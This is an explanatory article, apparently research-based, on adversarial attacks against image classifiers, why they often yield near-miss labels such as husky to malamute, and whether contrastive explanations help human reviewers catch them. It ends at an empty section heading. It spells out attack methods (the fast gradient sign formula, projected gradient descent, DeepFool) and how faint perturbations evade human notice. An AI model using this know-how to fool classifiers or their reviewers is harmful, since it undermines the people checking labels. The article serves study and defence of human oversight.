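# Adversarial images with near-miss labels, and whether contrastive explanations help people detect them

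## What are adversarial images, near-miss labels and contrastive explanations?

An adversarial image is a picture that someone has altered slightly to make an image classifier (a program that names what a picture shows) give it a wrong label. For example, an attacker might start with a photograph of a Siberian husky that a classifier labels correctly, then change the brightness of its pixels by amounts too small for most people to notice, so that the classifier labels the new version "Alaskan malamute". A human reviewer then sees the altered photograph with its label and must accept or reject the label. Malamutes, like huskies, are thick-coated sled dogs with pricked ears, so a reviewer who does not know how the breeds differ has little basis for deciding.

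Designers often attach an explanation to the label to help the reviewer. It may mark the part of the picture that most influenced the classifier's output, or show other photographs of malamutes. A contrastive explanation compares the two breeds to explain why the label is "malamute" rather than "husky". Whether any of these helps has to be tested, and the effect is hard to measure because a reviewer can catch more errors simply by rejecting more labels.

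### How a classifier arrives at a label

An image classifier receives a colour photograph as a list of numbers, three for each pixel, giving the strength of red, green and blue. At a common input size of 224 by 224 pixels, the list has 150,528 numbers. The classifier, a neural network, passes them through many layers of arithmetic and produces one score for each possible class. Much of this research uses ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, 120 of which are breeds of dog.

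The scores, called logits, can be any size. The softmax function converts them into numbers that add up to one, which people treat as probabilities, and the class with the largest number becomes the label (Carlini and Wagner, 2016, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*). The probability of a class is *e* raised to the power of its score, divided by the sum of *e* raised to the power of each class's score.

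In an invented example, the husky photograph scores 9.0 for husky, 8.4 for malamute and 7.0 for Eskimo dog, and far less for everything else. The probabilities are about 59, 33 and 8 percent, so the label is "husky". If the husky score falls by 0.5 and the malamute score rises by 0.5, the probabilities become 37 percent for husky and 55 percent for malamute, and the label changes to "malamute". Husky still ranks second. A *competing class* is a class other than the predicted one that the model also ranks highly, and after an error the true class is often among them. The reviewer usually sees only the top label, perhaps with its probability (the model's "confidence"), and so does not learn that husky was a close second.

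### Making an adversarial example

An *adversarial example* is an input changed slightly, on purpose, so that a model misclassifies it. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). Researchers define "slightly" by setting a limit, usually written ε, on the distance between the original and altered images.

Two measures of that distance are common. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single number in the list, so a limit of 0.01 (on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1) lets the attacker change every number by up to 0.01. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The two measures can rank the same two changes differently. Altering all 150,528 numbers by 0.01 gives an L-infinity distance of 0.01 and an L2 distance of about 3.9, whereas switching one number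 from 0 to 1 gives a distance of 1 on both. Carlini and Wagner caution that no such measure matches human perception perfectly. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, kept most of their experiments to changes of at most 16 brightness levels out of 255, which in their judgement people perceive as slight noise, if at all.

An attacker can aim for any wrong label (an *untargeted attack*) or for a specific one, such as "airplane" for a dog (a *targeted attack*). Stock and Cisse (2017) note in *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy* that targeted attacks often need a larger distortion, and that they get harder when the chosen label is far from those an untargeted attack would produce.

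The simplest attack in wide use is the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced. It starts from the loss, a number that training tries to keep low and that grows as the model gives the true class less probability. (For most classifiers it is the negative logarithm of that probability; in the husky example it rises from 0.52 to 1.00.) The attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the picture, which tells, for each of the 150,528 numbers, whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss. The attacker then throws away the size of each gradient entry, keeps its sign, and moves every number by exactly ε in the harmful direction:

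altered image = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x, y))

where x is the original picture, y its true class and J the loss. Any value that ends up darker than black or brighter than white goes back to the nearest valid value.

Such faint changes have a large effect because they all push the model's output in the same direction. Goodfellow and colleagues show this for a model that multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results. With n inputs and weights of average size m, the attack moves the sum by ε · m · n. For a 224-pixel colour image, changing each input by ε = 0.01 moves the sum by about 1,500 times the average weight size. Random noise of the same strength mostly cancels out. Deep networks are more complicated, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they behave linearly enough for the same reasoning to apply. Kurakin and colleagues found that the attack does work on a deep network, halving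 the accuracy of the ImageNet classifier Inception v3 with changes of at most 2 brightness levels.

Projected gradient descent repeats the same kind of step many times. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) start at a random point within the permitted distance of the original image and take a small signed step that raises the loss. If the step takes the image outside the limit, they bring it back inside, then compute a new gradient and repeat. Under an L-infinity limit, this projection clips any pixel value that has moved more than ε from its original value back to the edge of its permitted range. The fast gradient sign method is the one-step case. When Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around each of five small test images, the final losses clustered tightly. From this and similar runs,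 they conjectured that an attacker who uses only gradients will rarely do much better than projected gradient descent. Either method becomes targeted if the attacker lowers the loss for a chosen class instead of raising it for the true one.

An attacker does not need access to the model they want to fool, because an adversarial example made against one model may also fool another. This is called *transfer*, and Szegedy and colleagues observed it even between networks trained on separate sets of images. Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, distinguish targeted transfer, where the second model gives the label the attacker chose, from untargeted transfer, where it gives some other wrong label. Targeted transfer is much rarer than untargeted transfer.

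Models also misclassify unaltered photographs. If people recognise such a photograph easily, it is called a *natural adversarial image*. Ordinary test sets also contain many errors that are less clear-cut. Most user studies of explanations use these two kinds of unaltered image. Their results may not carry over to attacked images, because an unaltered photograph often has something visible that misled the model, such as an odd angle or a second object, whereas the error on an attacked image comes from a pattern that the reviewer cannot see.

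### Near-miss labels

A *near-miss label* is a wrong label whose class closely resembles the true class in meaning or appearance. Kurakin and colleagues noted that on ImageNet, an attack that only pushes an image away from its true class can produce "uninteresting misclassifications", such as one breed of sled dog for another. To avoid these, they devised a targeted attack that made the model label dogs as airplanes. Near misses matter more to a human reviewer, because anyone can reject the label "airplane" on a picture of a dog. They are also common. Ozbulak and colleagues found that 71 percent of adversarial examples that transferred between models received a label from the top five classes for the unaltered photograph.

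The resemblance can be purely visual. *Two-Stage Holistic and Contrastive Explanation of Image Classification*, by Xie, Li and colleagues, shows two unaltered photographs of screwdrivers. The classifier GoogleNet gave one a 49 percent probability of being a screwdriver and 38 percent of being a syringe. It gave the other 50 percent for syringe and 38 percent for screwdriver. Screwdrivers and syringes are very different kinds of object, but both have a handle and a thin shaft.

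Near-miss labels are hard to catch for two reasons. The label is plausible because it fits nearly everything visible in the picture, and the reviewer may not know what separates the classes. People can generally tell a screwdriver from a syringe once they look, so the danger there is inattention. Looking harder may not help with dog breeds. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) point out in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* that lay people know far less about breeds than about everyday objects, that many breeds look alike, and that dogs of a single breed vary a good deal. A reviewer who doesn't know the breeds will also find it hard to confirm a correct label, and one who has learned to distrust the model may reject good labels along with bad ones.

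Some researchers doubt that a near miss should count as a successful attack. Ozbulak and colleagues ask whether mistaking one brown dog for another is as serious as misreading a road sign. That depends on what the classifier is used for. If two lookalike classes call for different actions, such as an edible mushroom and a poisonous one, the near miss is the most harmful error and also the one a reviewer is least likely to catch.

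### Three aids for the reviewer

A *heatmap*, also called a saliency or attribution map, marks the regions of an image that most influenced a model's label. *Predicted-class examples* are training images from the class the model chose, usually those nearest to the input. Nguyen and colleagues showed three such images. *Contrastive examples* are training images from the predicted class shown together with training images from at least one competing class.

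For the altered husky, a heatmap might highlight the face and chest, showing that the model used the dog and not the snow behind it. That would rule out some errors, but the face and chest would matter just as much if the label were "husky". Xie and colleagues found almost identical heatmaps for the two labels in their screwdriver example. Three photographs of malamutes would let the reviewer compare the dog with malamutes, but not with huskies. If the system picks the photographs for their similarity to the input, they will show the most husky-like malamutes in the collection, which may make the wrong label seem more plausible. Contrastive examples show malamutes and huskies side by side, so the reviewer can judge which group the dog fits better.

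The reasoning behind the contrastive approach comes from philosophy and psychology. "Why P?" is a different question from "why P rather than Q?", where P is called the *fact* and Q the *foil*. Pricked ears and a thick coat are a fair answer to "why malamute?", but they don't answer "why malamute rather than husky?" because both breeds have them. An answer to the contrastive question has to cite a difference, such as the malamute's heavier build. Xie and colleagues cite a 2019 survey by Miller of more than 250 papers in philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, which found that people prefer explanations of why A and not B to explanations of A alone. This preference is weak evidence that contrastive explanations are useful, since people may like an explanation that doesn't improve their accuracy.

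The usefulness of a contrastive explanation depends on the choice of foil. Xie and colleagues list several practices, including using all other classes together, the class with the second-highest probability, or a class the user picks. To help a reviewer catch a near miss, the foil has to include the true class. "Why malamute rather than teapot?" has a good answer even when "malamute" is wrong, so answering it doesn't expose the error. The ranked list helps with this choice when the true class is just below the wrong one, but otherwise the aid offers little help.

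Contrastive examples do not show why the model made its error, as an explanation in the strict sense would. When an attack changes the model's label from husky to malamute, the cause is an invisible pixel pattern, which photographs of other dogs do not reveal. The photographs can only teach the reviewer more about the classes, but that may be enough for the reviewer to reject the label.

### Two tasks and one score

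Researchers test such aids with two kinds of task. In the *judging task*, a person sees an image and the model's label and says whether the label is right. Nguyen and colleagues used this task and also showed the model's confidence. Stock and Cisse asked more loosely whether the class was "relevant" for the image, so a person can reasonably answer yes to "wing" for a photograph that ImageNet labels "airliner". In the *prediction task*, a person guesses which label the model gave.

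People who are good at predicting a model's labels aren't necessarily good at judging whether those labels are correct, and vice versa. Someone who has noticed that a model tends to label dogs in snow as malamutes can predict its labels well without being able to tell a malamute from a husky. A dog breeder can judge the labels well without knowing how the model works. Of the two tasks, only judging matches what a reviewer does.

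Two rates describe performance on this task. The *error-catching rate* is the share of wrong labels that people reject, and the *false-rejection rate* is the share of correct labels that people reject. Neither means much alone. If 50 of 100 images have wrong labels and a reviewer rejects all 100, the error-catching rate is 100 percent, but so is the false-rejection rate, because the reviewer hasn't distinguished wrong labels from correct ones.

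Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that deals with telling two kinds of stimulus apart, combines the rates into a measure of *sensitivity*:

d′ = z(error-catching rate) − z(false-rejection rate)

The function z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A d′ of zero means that the reviewer rejects wrong and correct labels equally often. Because z is infinite at 0 and 100 percent, researchers adjust the counts. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes a standard correction, which adds one half to the number of rejections and one to the number of images. For the reviewer who rejects everything, both rates become 50.5/51, so the two z values are equal and d′ is 0.

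The table adds three more invented reviewers, who judge the same 100 images.

| Reviewer | Wrong labels rejected (of 50) | Correct labels rejected (of 50) | Correct decisions | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects everything | 50 | 50 | 50% | 0 |
| No aid | 25 | 8 | 67% | 1.0 |
| Aid that only arouses suspicion | 42 | 25 | 67% | 1.0 |
| Aid that teaches the difference | 42 | 8 | 84% | 2.0 |

Both aids raise the error-catching rate from 50 to 84 percent, so a study that reported only that figure would rate them equal. The suspicious reviewer has changed the *criterion*, the amount of doubt it takes to reject a label. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) makes the point that accuracy can change because a judge sees the difference better or because the judge becomes more suspicious. Accuracy also depends on the mix of images. If only 50 labels in 1,000 were wrong, the same suspicion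 would reduce correct decisions from 82 to 52 percent, with d′ still at 1.0.

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes this framework for studying how people detect errors in AI output generally. The framework is far from standard practice. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) objects that evaluations still focus on accuracy and how often people agree with the AI, and so miss shifts in the criterion.

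A stricter criterion is sometimes useful. The best criterion depends on how common errors are and how harmful a missed error is compared with a needless rejection, so a clinic would set it differently from a photo library. But a supervisor can make reviewers stricter without a heatmap or example image by telling them to reject when in doubt, so an explanation is worth adding to the judging task only if it raises d′.

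## Why does a small perturbation so often end in a similar class?

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model outputs any of ImageNet's 999 wrong labels, but the label it outputs is often similar to the correct one. An attacked husky, for example, is usually classified as another dog. The main reason is that some wrong labels require a much smaller change to the image than others, and anyone with access to the model can estimate how large a change each one requires.

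### The distance to each wrong label

Suppose that a classifier gives a picture the score z_y for its true class y and a lower score z_j for another class j. The boundary between the two classes is the set of pictures for which the scores are equal. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, estimated the distance to each boundary by treating the scores as if they changed along straight lines. If the attacker adds a small change r to the picture, the gap between the scores becomes approximately

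(z_y − z_j) + (∇z_y − ∇z_j) · r

where ∇z_y is the gradient of the score z_y with respect to the picture. The attacker looks for the shortest r that brings the gap to zero. It points directly against the difference between the two gradients, since any sideways movement adds length without closing the gap. Each unit of movement in that direction closes the gap by the L2 length of the difference, so

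distance to the boundary with class j ≈ (z_y − z_j) / ‖∇z_y − ∇z_j‖

The numerator is the true class's lead, and the denominator is the rate at which a perfectly aimed change uses it up. (Under an L-infinity limit, the denominator becomes the sum of the absolute values of the gradient difference.)

In another invented example, a photograph of a husky has a husky score 1.5 above its malamute score, and the gradient difference has length 3, so the malamute boundary is 0.5 away. The husky score is 11 above the teapot score, and that gradient difference has length 8, so the teapot boundary is 1.375 away. Husky's lead over teapot is more than seven times its lead over malamute, but the teapot boundary is less than three times as far away as the malamute boundary.

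The gradient difference in the denominator partly offsets the small score gap, because similar classes also have similar gradients. Most changes that lower the husky score lower the malamute score too, so the gap between them closes slowly. If the gradient difference for malamute were 1 instead of 3, the malamute boundary would be 1.5 away and the teapot boundary would be nearer. Near misses are therefore common but not guaranteed, since they occur only when similarity shrinks the score gap proportionally more than the gradient difference.

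The network's last layer helps explain why this is usually so. In most classifiers, it computes every score as a weighted sum of the same internal features. The distance to the boundary between two classes depends on where the photograph's features lie along the direction that separates the classes, and pictures of similar animals tend to lie close together along that direction. *Improving Adversarial Robustness with Self-Paced Hard-Class Pair Reweighting* (2022) reports that untargeted attacks tend to turn cats into dogs, and that cats and dogs are next to each other in a plot of the network's internal features. Similar weights alone don't bring a boundary closer. If the husky and malamute weights differed only half as much, the score gap and the gradient difference would both halve, and the distance would stay the same (ignoring the constant that many networks add to each score).

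The DeepFool attack uses this estimate to compute the distance for every class, moves the picture to the nearest boundary, and repeats from there until the label changes. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues caution that this greedy procedure may not find the smallest change. Even so, the changes it found for the ImageNet classifier GoogLeNet averaged only 0.19 percent of the picture's L2 length, against 4.7 percent for the fast gradient sign method.

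The fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent never compute these distances, but the loss steers them towards likely classes anyway. Differentiating the loss gives a sum over all the wrong classes:

∇J = Σ p_j (∇z_j − ∇z_y)

Here p_j is the probability that the model currently gives class j. The attack pushes the image towards every wrong class at once, weighting each by its probability. If the model gives a photograph of a husky 59 percent for husky, 33 for malamute and 8 for Eskimo dog, about four fifths of the weight goes to malamute and nearly all the rest to Eskimo dog, while teapot gets almost none. As the malamute probability rises, its share of the weight also grows.

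Experiments are consistent with this explanation. In *Adversarial Fooling Beyond "Flipping the Label"*, Mopuri, Shaj and Babu (2020) ran DeepFool on 10,000 ImageNet photographs that four classifiers had labelled correctly. In almost every case the attack swapped the top two labels, and the original label never fell below third place. In *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks*, Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues (2021) found that the closer the probabilities of the top two classes were, the smaller the change that projected gradient descent needed (a correlation of −0.64 with the L2 distance) and the more often the adversarial image transferred to other models (a correlation of 0.58).

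### Where transferred attacks land

DeepFool is designed to move an image toward the nearest decision boundary, so its near misses are unsurprising. *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, a larger study by Ozbulak and colleagues, is a harder test of this tendency because its attacks targeted randomly chosen classes.

The researchers used seven ImageNet classifiers. Five were convolutional networks (AlexNet, SqueezeNet, VGG-16, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121), which scan a picture with small filters, and two were vision transformers, which split it into patches and compare them. All seven labelled the 19,025 starting photographs correctly. For each photograph, they picked a random wrong class and used one model to push the picture towards it, with either projected gradient descent or Carlini and Wagner's attack, which searches for a small L2 change. If an attack failed, they tried another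 class, up to five times in all. At each step they checked whether any of the other six models had changed its label, and saved the examples with the smallest change.

This produced 289,244 adversarial examples that transferred, of which 71.1 percent were assigned to one of the unaltered photograph's top five classes. The true class ranked first, so these wrong labels all came from the other four, out of 999 possible wrong classes. Random wrong labels would be among those four 0.4 percent of the time. The second- and third-ranked classes alone accounted for 59.6 percent.

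Ozbulak and colleagues also grouped the classes with WordNet, a database that arranges nouns by meaning, and counted how often a wrong label came from the same group as the true one. In the table, "chance" is the share we would expect if every wrong class were equally likely.

| Group | Classes in group | Wrong labels from same group | Chance | Wrong labels from top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canines | 130 | 84.6% | 12.9% | 75.7% |
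| Birds | 59 | 71.4% | 5.8% | 71.3% |
| Felines | 13 | 51.3% | 1.2% | 75.9% |
| Wheeled vehicles | 43 | 58.6% | 4.2% | 80.0% |
| Musical instruments | 26 | 38.6% | 2.5% | 74.1% |
| Mechanisms | 12 | 1.6% | 1.1% | 63.8% |

Canines have the highest rate, but they also make up an eighth of ImageNet. Relative to chance, the feline rate is much higher, at about 43 times the expected rate, compared with 12 times for birds and between 6 and 7 times for canines. The rate for mechanisms is barely above chance, yet almost two thirds of their wrong labels came from the top five. Presumably WordNet groups mechanisms by function rather than appearance, so most of the classes that compete with a mechanism are in other groups.

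The type of model made little difference to how often attacked images of canines were still classified as canines. The share ranged from 80.2 percent on SqueezeNet to 91.0 percent on DenseNet-121, with the two transformers at 85.7 and 88.4 percent. Model type mattered more for how often the new label came from the model's original top five. On the smaller transformer, 60 percent of attacked bird images were classified as other birds, but only 41 percent received a top-five label. A wrong label can therefore be similar in meaning to the correct one without having been a leading candidate before the attack.

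The study's design limits what we can conclude from these figures about a direct attack. An attacker might aim for "teapot" on ResNet-50, and the study would count the result if VGG-16 then classified the image as "malamute". Because the targets were random, it is more striking that so many wrong labels were similar ones. However, the study saved the smallest change that fooled the second model, which favours images that have only just crossed that model's nearest boundary, where near misses are most likely.

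The attacks could also change each colour value by up to 38 levels out of 255, more than twice the 16 levels that Kurakin and colleagues treated as slight noise. In their companion study of source images, Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues applied random noise and contrast changes within the same limit, and 9,615 of 19,025 photographs changed label on at least one model. Some near misses may therefore be confusions that any disturbance would bring out.

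ImageNet inflates the rates because many of its classes are near-duplicates. For instance, it has separate classes for "sunglass" and "sunglasses". A classifier for ten unrelated objects would have few similar labels that an attack could produce.

### Similar looks and similar meanings

Two classes can be similar in meaning, appearance or both, and Mopuri and colleagues tried to measure the two kinds of similarity separately. For meaning, they used Wu-Palmer similarity, which depends on how far down the WordNet tree two words still share a branch. For appearance, they used the classifier's last layer, where each class has a list of weights that works as a template for its features. They took the cosine of the angle between two templates, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they have nothing in common. About 95 percent of class pairs score below 0.7 for meaning and below 0.1 for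 appearance, so the researchers used those values as thresholds for similarity.

The highest-ranked classes were generally similar in both meaning and appearance, but there were exceptions. DeepFool made GoogLeNet confuse brain coral with jackfruit. Brain coral is an animal colony and jackfruit is a large tropical fruit, but both have a bumpy, rounded surface. Their similarity in meaning is 0.46, well under the threshold for that measure, while their visual similarity is 0.23, more than twice the visual threshold. GoogLeNet had ranked the wrong label second before the attack.

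Backgrounds can have the same effect. GoogLeNet confused yurts with alps. Photographs of both often show open landscape and sky, although Mopuri and colleagues add that a yurt is roughly mountain-shaped. It also confused eggnog with mixing bowls, because eggnog nearly always appears in a bowl.

The visual measure's weakness is that it comes from the classifier's own weights, so it records which classes the model treats as similar, not which ones people find similar. Mopuri and colleagues answer that their four models largely agreed on the similarities, but models trained on the same photographs may share the same biases. A reviewer who sees a tent labelled "alp" can reject the label at once, however close the two classes are inside the network. Wrong labels are most likely to get past a reviewer when the classes are similar to both the model and the person, as with dog breeds.

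### Beyond the nearest boundary

DeepFool stops as soon as the label changes, but projected gradient descent usually continues until it has used up its steps, which moves the picture further into the wrong class. By then, one wrong class, for example malamute, holds most of the probability, so it gets nearly all the weight in the sum above. Further steps therefore tend to keep the same wrong label while making the true one less likely.

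Mopuri and colleagues measured how far the original label falls in the model's ranking after an attack. For each rank down to 100, they recorded how often the label ended up below that rank, then summarized the curve as an area between 0 and 1, where a higher score means the label fell further. DeepFool scored 0.02 on all four networks, while projected gradient descent scored between 0.68 and 0.83. An aid that takes its contrastive examples from the model's top-ranked classes would therefore nearly always include the true class after DeepFool, but after projected gradient descent the true class may rank far too low for the aid to reasonably show it.

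Projected gradient descent and the fast gradient sign method both gave labels further in meaning from the original than DeepFool did. Dog photographs still tended to get dog labels. On 800 photographs from 117 breeds, attacks tailored to each picture frequently made GoogLeNet name another breed.

An attacker who wants to reach a distant label reliably has to target it. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) notes that many untargeted attacks work by reducing the model's confidence in the correct label. If the image shows a husky, these attacks push it towards "teapot" only in proportion to the probability the model gives "teapot", which is close to zero. An attack that lowers the loss for "teapot" instead follows the gradient of the teapot score at full strength from the first step.

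A barely noticeable change can also be much larger than the one needed to reach the nearest class boundary. A mid-grey picture of 224 by 224 pixels has an L2 length of about 194. DeepFool's average perturbation for GoogLeNet is 0.19 percent of the picture's length, or roughly 0.4 in this case. Changing every colour value by 16 levels out of 255, which most people would barely notice, moves the picture by about 24. That is some 60 times the distance to the nearest boundary, so even a class several times further away can be within reach.

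Filus and Cruz-Duarte (2025), in *Semantically Guided Adversarial Testing of Vision Models Using Language Models*, tested how much the choice of target class affects an attack's success. They attacked three ImageNet classifiers (MobileNetV2, EfficientNetV2B0 and ResNet50V2), aiming at the class either most or least similar in meaning to the true one. In one version of the experiment, they used CLIP, a model trained on captioned pictures, to rate the similarity of the class names. Carlini and Wagner's attack then reached the similar class on 26 to 47 percent of images, depending on the classifier, and the dissimilar class on 1 to 9 percent. The one-step gradient attack reached the similar class on 12 to 27 percent and the dissimilar class on 0 to 1 percent. Projected gradient descent reached either target at least 99 percent of the time.

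Similarity thus makes a large difference to a weak attack and almost none to a strong one. When Filus and Cruz-Duarte aimed the one-step attack at the dissimilar class, the label still changed on 88 to 94 percent of images, but almost never to the chosen class. The experiment is recent, but the three network designs it used date from 2016 to 2021.

Higher resolution also reduces the change needed to reach a distant target class, relative to an untargeted attack. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) compares the average squared change per pixel value in targeted and untargeted attacks at several image resolutions. On pictures of vegetable seeds, a targeted attack needed 3.8 times the squared change of an untargeted one at a resolution of 64 pixels, but only 2.25 times at 400 pixels. Distance is proportional to the square root of this measure, so the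 targeted attack had to move the image roughly twice as far as the untargeted one at 64 pixels, and one and a half times as far at 400. The paper's theoretical analysis, which rests on what it calls mild assumptions, finds that the extra change needed to reach a chosen target becomes negligible as the number of pixels grows.

Some untargeted attacks end in a distant class. A universal perturbation is a single pattern added to every picture, and it tends to produce the same few labels whatever the pictures show. When Mopuri and colleagues applied one to 50,000 photographs, GoogLeNet's answers covered only 17 percent of the available classes. *Almost for Free* (2026) describes a related attack that runs every picture through the same small image filter. At the fainter of two strengths, a ResNet classifier labeled 39.1 percent of the successful attack images "window screen". At the stronger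 setting, the most common label was "swing", at 20.1 percent. If the labels were spread evenly, each class would get about 0.1 percent. The labels probably cluster because the filter adds the same kind of texture to every picture, and the classifier responds more to that texture than to the object.

### Models trained to resist attacks

In adversarial training, the standard defence, developers attack the training images as they go and teach the model to label the altered versions correctly. This makes attacks harder, but those that still succeed tend to produce a class similar to the correct one.

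In *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks*, Schwinn, Raab and colleagues (2021) examined 19 defended models on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. Untargeted attacks produced only a few different wrong labels, mostly within pairs of classes that were mistaken for each other, such as cat and dog or car and truck. Other common pairs, such as plane and ship or deer and frog, seemed to come more from shared backgrounds than from similarities between the objects.

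Schwinn and colleagues suspected that this narrow focus weakened the attacks, so they designed one that explores more classes and corrects for models with unusually large or small scores. It did better on all 19 models, but by less than one percentage point on 15 of them, so the similar class was apparently already close to the easiest target.

Defended models may show the pattern more clearly than ordinary ones. *Clustering Effect of (Linearized) Adversarial Robust Models* (2021) compares the same network with and without adversarial training on CIFAR-10. Attacks succeeded more easily between two animals than between an animal and a vehicle, particularly on the defended version. In *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training* (2021), which covers six image collections, few errors crossed such broad categories, and models often mistook the digits 6 and 8 for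 each other in photographs of house numbers. A plausible reason is that adversarial training discourages a model from relying on faint patterns that people can't see. The remaining errors would then be closer to the ones people make, and so harder for a reviewer to notice.

A dataset with only ten classes offers few labels close to "cat" other than "dog". *A Hierarchical Assessment of Adversarial Severity* (Jeanneret, Pérez and Arbelaez, 2021) used photographs of 1,010 species and scored each error by the smallest taxonomic group containing both the true and the predicted species: 1 for a shared genus, 2 for a family, 3 for an order and 4 for a taxonomic class, such as birds. For a model with ordinary adversarial training, errors averaged 3.25 both on unaltered photographs and under a projected gradient descent attack, while accuracy fell from 29.6 to 11.1 percent.

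About four fifths of the errors under attack were on photographs that the model had got wrong from the start. For the overall average to stay at 3.25, the new errors must have averaged almost the same distance, so the attack made mistakes more common but not more distant. An average of 3.25 is still much more distant than a confusion between two breeds of dog, so many of the wrong classes were only loosely similar to the right ones. Jeanneret and colleagues designed attacks that forced more distant errors, but those attacks fooled the model less often.

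### Does a near miss count as a successful attack?

Researchers disagree about whether to count these errors, and the choice can change a model's apparent safety a lot. Kurakin and colleagues avoided confusions between sled-dog breeds by targeting the class to which the model assigned the lowest probability. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) follows earlier advice that confusing two very similar breeds isn't meaningful, and reports ImageNet results only for targeted attacks. Mopuri and colleagues object to the "fooling rate", the share of pictures whose label changes, because it doesn't measure which label replaced the true one. They grant that a robust system should resist every such change.

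Other researchers have proposed grading the errors. *Improving Hierarchical Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) uses the term "hierarchical adversarial examples" for attacks that move a picture into a different broad category, on the grounds that such mistakes do much more harm. Carlini and Wagner excluded no classes but reported separate results for the easiest target, a random target and the hardest target. A near miss will often be the easiest target, and readers can see how far its results differ from the others.

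The argument for counting near misses as full failures is that a robustness claim concerns the worst an attacker can do. If a model is claimed to keep its label under any change below some limit, a switch from husky to malamute disproves the claim just as a switch to teapot would. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) bases its test on this view. Its targeted attacks try only the nine wrong classes with the highest scores, even on ImageNet. In 35 of 36 comparisons, one of these attacks found at least as many weaknesses as its untargeted version, and usually more.

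Both sides have a point, because they are measuring different things. Developers can count every changed label to measure how stable a model is, but that count doesn't measure how much harm the changes would do. Similarity between classes doesn't measure harm either, as the lookalike mushrooms show. A fair measure of harm would need a severity rating for each pair of classes, set by someone who knows what the labels are for.

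When a person checks the labels, leaving near misses out of a test is hard to defend. A test that scores only distant targets could rate a model as safe even if attacks could easily cause the errors that person is likely to accept.

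## What do people notice without any explanation?

A reviewer shown an adversarial photograph of a husky labelled "malamute" might notice that someone has altered the picture, recognise the dog as a husky, or realise that the model's label is wrong. These abilities are separate. A person can see a faint grain over the picture without knowing whether the label is right, and a person who misses the grain can still reject an obviously wrong label such as "teapot". Most experiments have tested one ability at a time, often with classes that everybody knows.

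### Spotting an altered picture

Small alterations are hard to see even for people who are looking for them. In *Unifying Model Explainability and Robustness via Machine-Checkable Concepts*, Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2020) surveyed online workers using small CIFAR-10 pictures enlarged to 256 by 256 pixels. In one survey, workers saw 100 pictures one at a time and said whether each was altered. The researchers had altered half of them with projected gradient descent. In the other survey, workers saw each altered picture next to its original and picked the altered one. Each survey had 25 workers and no time limit. The workers were right 49.8 percent of the time on single pictures and 58.8 percent on pairs, where guessing would give 50 percent on both.

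The same surveys also included much larger changes. Nanda and colleagues had built a defence that checks whether a picture contains the features it should share with other members of the predicted class. Fooling both this check and the classifier took changes about 17 times as large in L2 distance, and workers spotted them 85.0 percent of the time on single pictures and 95.7 percent of the time on pairs.

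The results for pairs can be converted to d′, a signal detection measure of how well people tell altered pictures from untouched ones. If people pick whichever picture looks more altered, d′ is √2 · z(share correct), which is about 0.3 for the ordinary attack and 2.4 for the larger one. Reviewers rarely have the original to compare with, though, so the results for single pictures are more realistic.

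*Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) reports a larger survey, in which 330 people judged photographs of birds. Each bird appeared in five versions, one unaltered and the others altered by up to 1, 2, 4 or 8 brightness levels out of 255. Participants did poorly on the faintest changes, but they spotted the alteration more than half the time at 4 levels and more than 80 percent of the time at 8. Four fifths of the pictures were altered, which might have led people to answer "altered" too often, but that bias would not make the detection rate rise with the size of the change. Seeing the same bird five times probably helped them.

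The attack in that study needed to change pixels by only one brightness level, rather than 4, to cut an ordinary ResNet50 classifier's accuracy on the bird species from 73.7 percent to 0.15 percent.

How visible an attack is depends on more than its size limit. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) introduces an attack on vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. People who knew to look for alterations flagged 42 percent of its pictures at a limit of 16 levels and 27.4 percent at 8. In a second test, ten participants saw ten pictures from each of four attacks, all with a limit of 16. The researchers told them that half of the 40 pictures were altered, though all were, and asked them to pick the 20 that looked most altered. Participants picked 84 percent of the pictures from one older attack and about 30 percent of those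 from the new one.

People with a background in machine learning can also miss altered pictures. In *IAP* (2025), 28 of them compared clean pictures with versions in which an attack had changed one patch. They identified the altered picture 94.5 percent of the time for a cruder attack, but 4.2 percent of the time for an attack that chose the patch's position and contents to escape notice. The rate could fall below the 50 percent expected from guessing between the two because participants could also answer that both pictures looked clean.

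An attacker who expects a human check can therefore choose a faint or well-hidden attack. The participants in these surveys were also looking for alterations, whereas a reviewer is thinking about the label. Even a reviewer who notices something odd doesn't know that the label is wrong, because ordinary photographs contain grain and compression marks, and a failed attack leaves the correct label in place.

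### Naming what the picture shows

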